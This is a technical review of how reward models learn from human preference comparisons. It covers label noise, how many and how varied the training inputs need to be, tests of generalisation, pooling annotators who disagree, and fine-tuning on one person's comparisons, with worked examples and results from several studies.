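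A smaller experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the labels. The same annotators checked three similar subsets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each. The average score started at 71.0 and rose to 71.4 when annotators checked the labels with only the conversation and the two responses. It reached 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response should contain, and 74.2 when they could also use search engines, run code and consult language models. The most thorough checking thus scored 2.8 points higher than the most basic. At the rate in the summarisation study, a gain of that size would take between two and three doublings of the data, although scores on such different tests are only loosely comparable.

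Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, found that removing comparisons that labellers felt unsure about made their reward model less accurate, and that dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. The two results are compatible if the errors were of different kinds. Stiennon and colleagues had trained and monitored their labellers, so even hesitant judgements probably carried some information. More data also averages out random mistakes, but not systematic ones such as an automatic labeller's bias towards long answers.

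### A count of training environments

The clearest controlled test of how many inputs are enough comes from video games. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020) created Procgen, a set of 16 simple games in which a program can generate practically unlimited levels. They trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels of each game and tested them on new levels.

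Every agent trained for 200 million time steps regardless of the number of levels, so the average per level ranged from 2 million steps with the smallest set to 2,000 with the largest. Agents overfit strongly to small sets of levels in almost every game, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap in performance between familiar and new levels. For routine testing, Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels, near the point where agents begin to generalise.

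In many games, agents trained on more levels eventually did better even on their training levels, although the total amount of practice was fixed and they had less of it on each level. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set prepare the agent for the harder ones.

The researchers also gave agents the same levels in the same order every time. Agents moved on only when they completed a level, and they rarely got past the twentieth. Most became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the order and drew new levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general about the game.

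The Procgen agents learned from the game's own score, not from preferences or a reward model. The figure of 10,000 could be too high for a reward model built on a pretrained network, because these agents had to learn to process images from scratch. It could also be too low, because human comparisons contain errors and a robot's surroundings vary more than a simple game. It still seems likely that a reward model could be trained very heavily on each of a few hundred inputs and remain unable to handle new ones.

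### Why coverage matters as well as the count

Even a training set of ten thousand inputs can fail to cover what the reward model will have to judge. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains a reward model's accuracy with two quantities, margin and connectivity. The margin of a pair is the difference between the true scores of its two items. Connectivity measures how well the training comparisons determine the scores that matter in use.

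Suppose annotators have compared answer A with B and answer C with D thousands of times, and A and C usually win. Scores of 1, 0, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these results exactly as well as scores of 1, 0, 11 and 10. Under the first set of scores A and C are equally good, and under the second C is far better. No further comparison within either pair can distinguish the two sets, but a comparison between B and C would begin to.

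Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity as

$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\ \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{use}}(f-g)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two reward functions the model could learn, and $\Delta f$ is the score gap that $f$ gives to a pair. The numerator measures how much the two functions disagree on the training comparisons, and the denominator how much they disagree about responses to the same input when the model is in use. Taking the smallest ratio finds the two functions that are hardest to distinguish using the training data. If two functions agree on every training comparison but differ in use, connectivity is zero.

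For the four answers, assuming that each is equally likely to come up in use, the formula gives these values:

| Share of comparisons | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| A–B 50%, C–D 50% | 0 |
| A–B 49.5%, C–D 49.5%, B–C 1% | 0.04 |
| A–B, B–C and C–D, a third each | 0.78 |
| All six pairs equally | 2.67 |

A neural network doesn't store a separate score for each answer, so it can use shared features to link answers that nobody has compared. But connectivity can still be zero. In a reward model that adds up weighted features, this happens if some feature that varies in use never differs between the two responses in any training comparison, however many inputs the data contain.

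Margin comes in because a model can misjudge a gap and still get the order right. If the true gap is 2 and the model estimates 0.5, it is off by 1.5 but still prefers the right response. From this, Pukdee and colleagues derive a lower bound on accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \ \geq\ \Pr\big(|\text{true gap}| \geq k\big) - \frac{C}{k^2\lambda}$$

The bound holds with high probability for every positive $k$, and $C$ shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. Suppose that 90% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 0.5 and that $C/\lambda$ is 0.04. With $k = 0.5$, the model is right on at least 90% − 16% = 74% of pairs. Doubling the connectivity $\lambda$ halves the penalty to 8%, which raises the guarantee to 82%. When connectivity is zero, the bound gives no guarantee, however many comparisons there are.

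To test these ideas on real data, Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and trained a simple reward model on each set, using features from the same frozen language model. They tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with labels from one of the *Skywork-Reward-V2* models.

| Training data | Main content | Margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
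|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | Answers on Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | General instructions | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

With the same number of comparisons, accuracy varied by eight points. At 1.1 points per doubling, closing that gap would take more than a hundred times as much data, if more data could close it at all. SHP beat both safety datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the idea that its comparisons cover more of what general instructions require.

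Four datasets are too few to test the theory properly, though. Against the theory, PKU-SafeRLHF gave slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF despite having about a quarter of the connectivity and a slightly smaller margin. The UltraFeedback model also had the advantage of being trained and tested on data from the same source. In simulations with only 16 items, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy, so connectivity is more useful for warning of poor accuracy than for predicting a score.

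### Tests on new scenes and camera paths

The number of inputs in a dataset can overstate their diversity. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare paths for a mobile robot, drawn over the view from its camera. Their dataset has 187,920 scenes with four paths each, which gives six pairs per scene and 1,127,520 comparisons in total. But the scenes come from only 124 recordings, an average of about 1,500 per recording, and many scenes within a recording probably look alike.

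The researchers held out 25 whole recordings for the final test. Their reward model's accuracy fell from 87.66% on the validation set to 83.01% on the held-out recordings. Its average loss rose from 0.32 to 0.45, which suggests that the model made more confident mistakes on the new recordings.

Seneviratne and colleagues don't state how they drew the validation set, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from new surroundings. If the validation scenes came from the same recordings as the training scenes, the drop of 4.65 points roughly measures the effect of moving to new recordings. The validation figure is also the best of five model settings, which inflates it slightly.

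Even 83% may overstate how well the model would judge paths from a different planner. One of the four paths in each scene was the recorded one, and two were rotated copies of it. For the fourth, the researchers asked an annotator which side the robot should favour and usually generated a path towards that side. A reward model might learn to recognise how a path was made, and this shortcut would work just as well on the held-out recordings.

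In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed both the starting images and the camera paths between training and testing. They trained a model to compare videos from world models, which generate a moving scene in response to camera commands. The model writes a judgement on two videos instead of scoring each separately, but developers use it for the same purpose as a reward model. The training data had 50,000 pairs of videos and 224 camera paths. The test had 760 pairs, with new starting images and 224 new paths of 23 steps instead of 11.

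The model agreed with people on 77.6% of pairs for following the commands, 81.3% for appearance and 73.0% for motion, where annotators could also declare a tie. Before this training, the same network agreed with them on between 44% and 48%. Some of what it learned clearly carried over to new images and longer paths, though most of the video generators were the same in training and testing. Measuring how much accuracy the model lost on the new inputs would also require its scores on familiar images and paths.

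Cleaner labels made a large difference here too. When Wang and colleagues trained on another model's uncorrected judgements, average agreement was 68.7%. It rose to 75.9% after an AI agent checked the judgements against the video frames, and to 77.3% after people reviewed the agent's changes.

### Tests on new prompts

For language, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust when a prompt calls for a different kind of answer. Each of the benchmark's 1,097 items has four responses to the same task in different styles, and a set of prompts that each make one response the best choice. In one item about the meaning of "armed robbery", one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation suitable for a teenagers' workshop. Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt.

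A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it would order exactly half of the pairs correctly and pick the right response a quarter of the time. The best of the 24 models that Zhou and Li tested ordered 69.97% of the pairs correctly and picked the right response 49.27% of the time. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and people checked a random fifth of the items, so some of the errors may come from prompts that don't favour the intended response strongly enough.

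A different approach is to look for inputs on which reward models disagree. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, did this for ten reward models as follows:

1. Take 1,000 prompts from existing benchmarks, rewritten to be harder and less familiar, and collect five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.
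2. Score every response with every reward model, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
3. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, find the ten pairs of responses on which their score gaps differ most.
4. Ask a strong language model which response is better, and rank the reward models by how often they were right.

This needs 450 judgements, whereas judging every possible pair of responses would need 10,000. The language-model judge agreed with the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of a sample of 200 pairs.

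The ranking differed sharply from that on ordinary benchmarks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model from *Skywork-Reward-V2*, which had led the benchmarks in its own release, came last with 24.9% agreement. An older 27-billion-parameter model from the same developer came first with 91.6%.

The score of 24.9% comes from pairs on which two models tend to disagree, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons. When two models prefer opposite responses, one of them must be wrong, and the average agreement across the ten models was almost exactly 50%. The rescaling may also have affected the ranking. If a few extreme scores stretch a model's range, rescaling shrinks the gaps between its other scores, and the contest will mostly choose pairs whose two responses get very different scores from its opponent.

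The two language tests also rank models differently. Models from *Skywork-Reward-V2* were among the strongest on RMGAP, where prompts specify the kind of answer required, and among the weakest in the contest. Luo and colleagues print examples in which some reward models chose short answers where the judge preferred more depth. Whether a training set covered enough inputs therefore depends partly on which new inputs a developer tests.

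### Using data from other tasks

A reward model can learn some of what it needs for a new task from comparisons on other tasks. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, first trained a reward model on comparisons from ten simulated robot tasks, then adapted it to six new ones. Training on comparisons of window and drawer opening, for example, can help a model score attempts to open a door.

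They used meta-learning, which looks for starting weights that a little training can adapt to many tasks. If $\psi$ stands for the weights and $D_i$ for the comparisons from task $i$, the update is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi \sum_i L\big(\psi - \alpha\nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i),\ D_i\big)$$

The inner expression is one training step on task $i$, of size $\alpha$. The outer expression then updates the starting weights, with a step of size $\beta$, in the direction that would have lowered the loss after that inner step. This method looks for weights that are easy to improve, whereas ordinary training on the pooled tasks looks for weights that already work well on average.

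The robot practises a new task while an annotator occasionally compares short clips of its behaviour. After each batch of comparisons, the reward model returns to its starting weights and trains again on all the comparisons so far. A version that started from the same weights but never returned to them did worse.

Hejna and Sadigh gave their method one-twentieth of the comparisons that an earlier method, PEBBLE, had used. PEBBLE had needed 25,000 for opening a drawer, so a twentieth would be 1,250. With the smaller number of comparisons, the new method solved almost all of the tasks with a success rate near 100%, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful.

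The twentyfold saving excludes the comparisons from the ten earlier tasks. A program generated all the preferences from known reward functions, so those earlier comparisons required no human labelling and contained no mistakes. The tasks also came from a single benchmark of tabletop manipulation. The researchers measured whether the robot succeeded, not how accurately the reward model ordered new comparisons, so a fairly crude reward model might have been enough. Still, data from ten tasks replaced most of the new feedback here, which suggests that a developer should check how much related data is available before deciding how many new inputs to collect.

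### How to find the number for a particular dataset

Published figures come from different tasks and count different things, so a developer's own pilot data gives the most reliable estimate. The developer can keep the number of comparisons per input fixed, increase the number of inputs, and measure how accuracy on unseen inputs changes.

1. **Split by input.** Before training anything, set aside a random sample of inputs for testing, keeping whole conversations or recordings together. If the model will face other kinds of input, such as new buildings or new subjects, hold out a few whole kinds as a separate test.
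2. **Fix $m$, the comparisons per input, and vary $n$, the number of inputs.** With 2,000 training inputs, for example, train on 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000. Keep the model and the mix of inputs the same, and choose the number of training steps separately for each size, since a small dataset overfits sooner.
3. **Repeat each size.** Draw several random subsets and use several random seeds. Stiennon and colleagues found that both the order of the data and the starting weights of the scoring layer affected their results.
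4. **Measure accuracy twice.** Test each model on new inputs, and also on withheld comparisons from its training inputs. If it does much better on the training inputs, more inputs should help. If both figures are low and close together, the cause is more likely to be noisy labels or too small a model.
5. **Extrapolate by one or two doublings.** Plot accuracy on new inputs against the number of doublings, and see how quickly the gains shrink.

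The test set has to be large enough to show small gains. At 70% accuracy, 1,000 independent test comparisons give a standard error of about 1.4 points, which is more than the gain from a doubling in the summarisation study. Cutting the standard error to 0.5 points takes about 8,400 comparisons, or more if several share an input. Testing every model on the same comparisons helps, because much of the error cancels in the difference between their accuracies.

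Suppose the pilot gives these invented results:

| Inputs | Accuracy on new inputs | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 62.0% | – |
| 500 | 65.0% | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 67.1% | 2.1 |
| 2,000 | 68.6% | 1.5 |

Each doubling of the number of inputs raises accuracy by about 0.7 times as much as the one before. If that continues, 4,000 inputs will give about 69.7%, and accuracy will level off at about 72%. Getting within a percentage point of that level would take four more doublings, to 32,000 inputs.

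The forecast for 4,000 inputs is fairly reliable, but the forecast for the final level isn't. If the last measurement had been 68.9% instead of 68.6%, the last two gains would imply 70.4% at 4,000 inputs and a final level of about 80%. An error of 0.3 points in one measurement changes the forecast for 4,000 inputs by less than a point and the forecast for the final level by more than seven. It is safer to double the number of inputs once, measure again and then decide whether to double it again.

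A team can use the same pilot to check whether new inputs are the best use of its budget. It would train once more on 1,000 inputs, with twice as many comparisons on each, and compare the result with the 68.6% from 2,000 inputs. It would then divide each gain over 67.1% by its cost, including the work of writing prompts or setting up scenes. If the extra comparisons add 0.6 points for $500 and the extra inputs add 1.5 points for $2,000, the comparisons are the better buy for now, even though the inputs raise accuracy more.

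## What does pooling several annotators do to the reward model?

Most reward models are pooled models, meaning developers train them on many people's comparisons without giving the model information about who made each one. Pooling adds comparisons, usually on new inputs, and gives each person's habits less weight, which helps where people agree. But the model still has only one score for each response, so where people disagree, it has to average their preferences.

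If 20 annotators judge 150 different prompts each, the pool covers 3,000 prompts and is much less likely than any one person's data to miss a rare subject. Suppose one of the 20 always picks the longer response and the others don't care about length. A model trained on her comparisons alone would learn that the longer response always wins. In the pool, the longer of two otherwise equal responses wins 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of only 0.10.

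Pooling doesn't average out habits that most annotators share, which may include a preference for long answers. If all 20 people judge the same 150 prompts, pooling also adds no new inputs. It gives each pair several labels, which mainly makes the labels more reliable.

### One score for people who disagree

The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a population in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats. Call the direct answer A and the other one B, and suppose that everyone picks their own group's favourite with probability 0.9. The pooled probability of A and the score gap that fits it are

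$$P(A) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58, \qquad \ln\frac{0.58}{0.42} = 0.32$$

| | Probability of choosing A | Score gap, A minus B | How often a model that picks A agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 0.90 | +2.20 | 90% |
| Second group (40%) | 0.10 | −2.20 | 10% |
| Everyone pooled | 0.58 | +0.32 | 58% |

The pooled model picks A for everyone. More comparisons won't change this, because they only bring the estimated gap closer to 0.32. The labels would look the same if every annotator were nearly indifferent and picked A 58% of the time, so a developer can't tell whether the population is divided or indifferent without knowing who made each comparison.

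The overall accuracy doesn't show how much less accurate the pooled model is for one group than for the other. If a third of all pairs divide people like this, and everyone picks the same favourite with probability 0.9 on the rest, the pooled model is right 79% of the time overall, but 90% for the first group and 63% for the second. The position paper adds that one person can be in the minority on several matters at once, such as formality, detail and style. If these three tastes each split 60 to 40 independently, the pooled model suits only 22% of people on all three.

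Pooling also gives little extra weight to strong preferences. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users prefer other content by a score gap of 1 and 20% prefer the grant information by a gap of 6. The average gap is 0.4 in favour of the grant information, but users choose it in only 41% of comparisons, so the pooled model ranks it lower. An annotator can pick a response only once per comparison, however much the choice matters to them, so a gap of 6 produces barely more wins than a gap of 3.

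With more than two responses, the pooled ranking can go against the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons each wins against the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%, so the model puts B first. The 60% could get A to the top by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. Annotators who know how developers will use their answers may therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences.

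How much a divided population loses also depends on how developers use the scores. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that pooled training can amount to picking a labeller at random for each query and following that person's choice. This holds if everyone's preferences are weighted sums of the same features, the queries in deployment resemble those in training, and the model chooses each response with its Bradley–Terry probability. In the example above, such a model would give answer A 58% of the time. If the system instead always returned the highest-scoring response, it would give A every time, and the second group would never get the answer it prefers.

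Wojtowicz and colleagues also fitted preferences to the choices of 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers. In their calculations, a model trained on the pooled choices served some of these people worse than one that chose at random. In data on kidney allocation and food donations, however, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in how strong those preferences were. A single score can then order nearly every pair correctly for everyone.

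### How often people disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how common real disagreement is, using the individual labels from two datasets with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators favoured different responses in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases where people had only slight preferences. In a sample of these pairs, answer length contributed to 38% and 44% of the disagreements, while errors in a response contributed to only 14% and 24%; a disagreement could have more than one cause. Much of what developers treat as label noise is therefore a difference in taste.

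The averaging example implies that a reward model should give similar scores to two responses when people disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues found that the score gaps on these pairs were instead about as wide as on pairs where annotators agreed. This is partly because developers often train on the majority's choice. If people pick A 58% of the time, the majority of a large panel will pick A almost every time, so the model learns to be nearly certain that A is better. But models trained on every individual label were little better at distinguishing the two kinds of pair. They were less confident in general. On pairs where annotators agreed, they gave their preferred response an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for models trained on majority labels.

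To address this, the researchers predicted a range of scores for each response instead of a single number, which made it easier to spot pairs of responses that people disagree about. A developer could use the range to make the language model ask what the user wants, but it doesn't show which users prefer which response.

### Predicting people who weren't in the pool

Ouyang and colleagues ran an early test of whether pooled reward models generalise to new people as part of the 2022 InstructGPT project. They split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been held out once. The models predicted the preferences of held-out labellers with 69.6% (±0.9) accuracy, compared with 72.4% (±0.4) for the labellers used in training.

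A drop of 2.8 points is small, but the people in the held-out groups were similar to those whose choices trained the model. OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors, partly for how well they agreed with the researchers on a trial task. They followed the same detailed instructions and asked the researchers questions in a shared chat room. Most were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. All of this makes people's choices more alike, so the test probably understates the disagreement among the public. The screening may matter less than the rest, though, because the project's second set of labellers had not been screened and still agreed with each other slightly more often than the first set did.

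Disagreement between annotators can also go unnoticed when the responses they compare reflect similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using answers written to reflect different values, such as religious and secular replies to someone in mourning. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when they drew four answers from a language model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets on average included one that leaned towards traditional values. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised this to 60%. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers mostly compared outputs from similar versions of one model, so they may have had few chances to disagree about values.

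More recent results cover a wider range of people. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, trained pooled models on three datasets and tested them on users seen in training and on new users. One dataset, PersonalLLM, has simulated users whose diversity researchers can adjust.

| Dataset | Accuracy on familiar people | Accuracy on new people |
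|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT labellers | 72.4% | 69.6% |
| PersonalLLM, similar users | 94.8% | 94.6% |
| PersonalLLM, very diverse users | 90.3% | 90.5% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 comparisons per user | 61.5% | 60.4% |
| PRISM | 60.0% | 60.2% |

Reward models trained on pooled annotators are almost as accurate for new users as for familiar ones, even when users are very diverse. These models have no information about who is choosing, so they can't learn much about any individual. Averaging reduces accuracy about equally for both groups, and making the simulated users more diverse lowered it by more than four points for each. A small accuracy gap between familiar and new users therefore doesn't show that the model serves everyone well.

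Personalising the reward model can recover some of the loss. Lee and colleagues' method, which estimates each user's tastes from a few of their comparisons, reached 95.3% on the very diverse users, compared with 90.4% for the pooled model. But four earlier personalised methods scored only 86.6% to 89.0%, so personalising doesn't help if the model estimates each user's tastes badly.

### When annotators write the examples

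Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found a much larger failure to generalise to new people. Their annotators wrote examples, such as quiz questions with wrong answers to choose from, instead of judging existing ones. The researchers trained a language model on each of three datasets and tested it on examples by five people whose work was left out of training. They did this with five such groups per dataset and compared the results with those from random splits of the same size.

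On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, accuracy was between 12 and 23 points lower for all five groups. The exact figures are unreliable because each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, but a drop in all five is hard to explain by chance. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for only some of the groups, by up to 10 points on one and 5 on the other.

Some writers' examples could be harder than others'. To test this, Geva and colleagues took the five most productive writers in each dataset and moved some of their examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy on those writers' remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on the two question-answering datasets, so the model had done worse before because it had not learned those writers' habits. Accuracy hardly changed on the third dataset, which had 380 writers and about 400,000 examples.

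People who only choose between two responses leave no such traces in the text. But PRISM's users judged replies to their own prompts, so a reward model could in principle learn to link a user's writing to that user's tastes. The pooled model in the table above shows no sign of this: it did no better on PRISM users seen in training than on new ones. It had only 0.6 billion parameters, though, and a larger model might pick up more.

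### Adding annotators without adding comparisons

A bigger pool of annotators usually brings more comparisons, which makes it hard to see what the extra people contribute. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (*PrefMoE*, 2026) kept the number of pairs fixed and took the labels from 10, 25, 50 or 100 people, who had compared clips of simulated robots running and hopping. They trained the robots with each reward model and scored the robots' movement on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance.

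The paper mainly compares PrefMMT, an ordinary model with one scoring module, with its own design, PrefMoE, which has four. PrefMoE also has a small routing network that sets how much each module counts towards a clip's score, depending on the clip. With 10 annotators, the two models did about equally well. As the number of annotators grew, PrefMMT got sharply worse while PrefMoE hardly changed. With 100 annotators, PrefMMT scored 77.4 and PrefMoE scored 84.3, a difference of 6.9 points. A version of PrefMoE with two modules scored 4.2 points higher than PrefMMT.

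Yuan and colleagues argue that several modules can specialise in conflicting criteria that a single module would have to compromise between. On one hopping task, one module seemed to score stability and another forward progress. But the routing network receives only the clip as input, not the annotator's identity. If two people disagree about the same pair, the mixture still gives both of them the same answer, as in the example with A and B. Its advantage must come from something else, perhaps from preventing disagreements about one kind of movement from distorting the scores of another.

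Alternatively, the mixture may cope better with mistakes. A larger pool brings in more careless labels as well as more tastes, and this design can't separate their effects. In a further test, the researchers kept all 100 annotators and randomly reversed some labels.

| Model | No labels reversed | 30% of labels reversed |
|---|---|---|
| One scoring module | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| Four scoring modules | 84.3 | about 74 |
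| Model that filters out suspect labels | 67.3 | 59.8 |

Random errors alone widened the gap between the first two models from 7 points to about 17, so noise could explain much of what happened when the pool grew. But the model that filters out suspect labels also got worse with larger pools, even though it withstood random errors best, which suggests that real disagreement may have contributed too. The scores measure how well the robots ran by the benchmark's own standard, so they don't show which reward model would better predict the annotators' choices.

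### Does the number of annotators matter in itself?

*Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling* (Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues, 2024) studies models that predict how a particular person will label a text, for example as hateful or not. This is classification, but it shows directly what pooling hides. One of the paper's seven datasets contains tweets about Brexit labelled by six people, three Muslim immigrants to the UK and three people with a Western background. The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms.

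| Model | Predicting the majority label | Predicting each person's label |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 72.7 | 68.6 |
| Text and annotator's identity | 72.2 | 77.6 |

Identity made a nine-point difference to the predictions for individuals but no apparent difference to those for the majority label.

The researchers then cut the datasets into many smaller ones and measured how much knowing the annotator improved predictions. In datasets with up to 18 annotators, the improvement correlated weakly with the number of annotators (0.16) and much more strongly with the number of labels per annotator (0.42). Above 18 annotators, neither correlation was significant. In separate runs that held the number of annotators fixed, the correlation with labels per annotator was 0.47, and on most datasets the improvement levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per annotator.

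## Does it help to train on everyone first and then fine-tune on one person?

A developer who wants to predict one person's choices can train a reward model on that person's comparisons alone, but there are usually few of them. Pooling everyone's comparisons gives the developer much more data, but the data partly reflect other people's tastes. Individual fine-tuning is a compromise in which the developer trains a model on the pooled data, then trains it a little further on the one person's comparisons. Statisticians call this approach partial pooling, and a small calculation shows why it should work.

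### Why a mixture beats either extreme

Suppose the reward model estimates one number for each person, such as how strongly she favours short answers. People's true values vary around the population average $\mu$ with variance 1, and each comparison measures a person's value with noise of variance 10. The pooled data are enough to estimate $\mu$ almost exactly.

With $m$ comparisons from one person, the average of her own measurements, $\bar z$, has an expected squared error of $10/m$. Using $\mu$ for everyone has an expected squared error of 1. The developer can also mix the two, with a weight $w$ on the person's own data:

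$$\hat\theta = w\,\bar z + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad \text{expected squared error} = w^2\,\frac{10}{m} + (1-w)^2$$

The error is smallest when $w = m/(m+10)$, where it equals $10/(m+10)$.

| Comparisons from the person | Error, own data alone | Error, population average | Error, best mixture | Weight on own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 9% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
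| 20 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.09 | 91% |

With five comparisons from a person, their own data predict their preferences less accurately than the average across people does, but adding those data to the average still reduces its error by a third. With 100 comparisons, adding the pooled data barely improves on the person's own.

A noise variance of 10 is realistic. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one comparison measures a score gap with a variance of about $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. This variance is 4 when both responses are equally likely to win and about 10 when one wins 89% of the time.

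People differ more in some aspects of taste than in others. They hardly differ in their dislike of garbled text, for example. If the variance between people were 0.01 instead of 1, the best weight on a person's own data would be only 9%, even with 100 comparisons. An ideal method would therefore use a different weight for each aspect of taste.

### How fine-tuning approximates the mixture

If we fine-tune the single number above by gradient descent, starting from $\mu$, and each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to $\bar z$, the weight on the person's own data after $t$ steps is $1 - 0.9^t$. Four steps give a weight of 34%, close to the best value for five comparisons. Reaching 91%, the best value for 100 comparisons, takes 23 steps. If training continues until it converges, the weight goes to 100% and the pooled start no longer affects the result.

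Starting from the pooled model can still affect a neural network's scores after long fine-tuning, because one person's comparisons leave much of the network's behaviour undetermined. If that person has never judged advice about bleach, the fine-tuned model scores it mostly as the pooled model did. For a model trained only on that person's comparisons, the only other source of information about such advice is the original language model.

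Fine-tuning only roughly approximates the ideal mixture. It changes a feature's influence according to how much that feature varies in the person's comparisons, not how much people disagree about it. If the short answers she chose happen to contain spelling mistakes, a few steps of training may lead the model to predict that she likes mistakes.

*Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a version that fine-tunes a reward model on one user's past comparisons for only three steps, scores a new pair, and then restores the original weights before the next pair, even if it comes from the same user. Restoring the weights keeps errors from building up over successive rounds of fine-tuning.

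Another approach is to choose a better starting point for fine-tuning. *One Adapts to Any* represents each person's reward as a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions. Only the weights adapt to the person, so there is less to overfit. It learns the starting weights through meta-learning, treating each person as a task. Hejna and Sadigh used meta-learning to prepare a reward model for new robot tasks.

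Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, fine-tuned a pooled reward model for one epoch on 30, 100 or 300 comparisons from a new simulated user. They compared it with Group Preference Optimization, which meta-trains a small network to predict a person's choices from a few examples given as input. The meta-trained network was much more accurate than the fine-tuned model, and came close to models trained on 100,000 comparisons from one user. Using the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model unchanged. The researchers didn't train a reward model on the new user's 30 to 300 comparisons alone, so we can't tell from this experiment how much starting from the pooled model helped.

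### People far from the average

The mixture that is best on average across people is not best for every person. If someone's true value is a distance $d$ from the average, the expected squared error for that person is $w^2 \cdot 10/m + (1-w)^2 d^2$.

| Distance from the average | Mixture, 5 comparisons | Mixture, 100 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.116 |
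| 3 | 4.22 | 0.157 |
| *Own data alone, at any distance* | *2.00* | *0.100* |

A person is better off without the pool when $d^2$ exceeds $2 + 10/m$. With five comparisons, this means a distance of more than 2, which describes about 5% of people if tastes follow a bell curve. With 100 comparisons, the threshold drops to about 1.45 and 15% of people are beyond it, but the pool does them much less harm.

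Dong and colleagues ran experiments on PersonalLLM, in which each of the eight main simulated users is an existing reward model. One of these users agrees with the majority on only 33% of comparisons. The pooled model failed to capture this user's preferences, while a reward model trained on that user alone succeeded. A model that learned shared and individual preferences together succeeded only partly, as the formula would suggest for someone so far from the average.

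### A three-stage experiment

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, compared customised reward models with and without earlier training on general preferences. Their full method has three stages:

1. **Base training.** Start from a language model. They used LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, and Alpaca, which is LLaMA after further training to follow instructions.
2. **General fine-tuning.** Add a scoring layer and train on general human preferences, in the main version about 91,000 comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.
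3. **Customised fine-tuning.** Continue training on the preferences of one customer.

The "customers" were four fields of work, with ChatGPT playing a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. ChatGPT answered 13,000 instructions in each role, and Cheng and colleagues kept the original answer to each instruction as a fifth option. They didn't have anyone judge the pairs, but assumed that each field prefers its own answer to the other four, which gives four comparisons per instruction, or 52,000 per field.

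The table shows held-out accuracy for the models built on LLaMA.

| Field | Without general stage | With general stage |
|---|---|---|
| Academia | 73.9% | 80.9% |
| Business | 72.3% | 78.2% |
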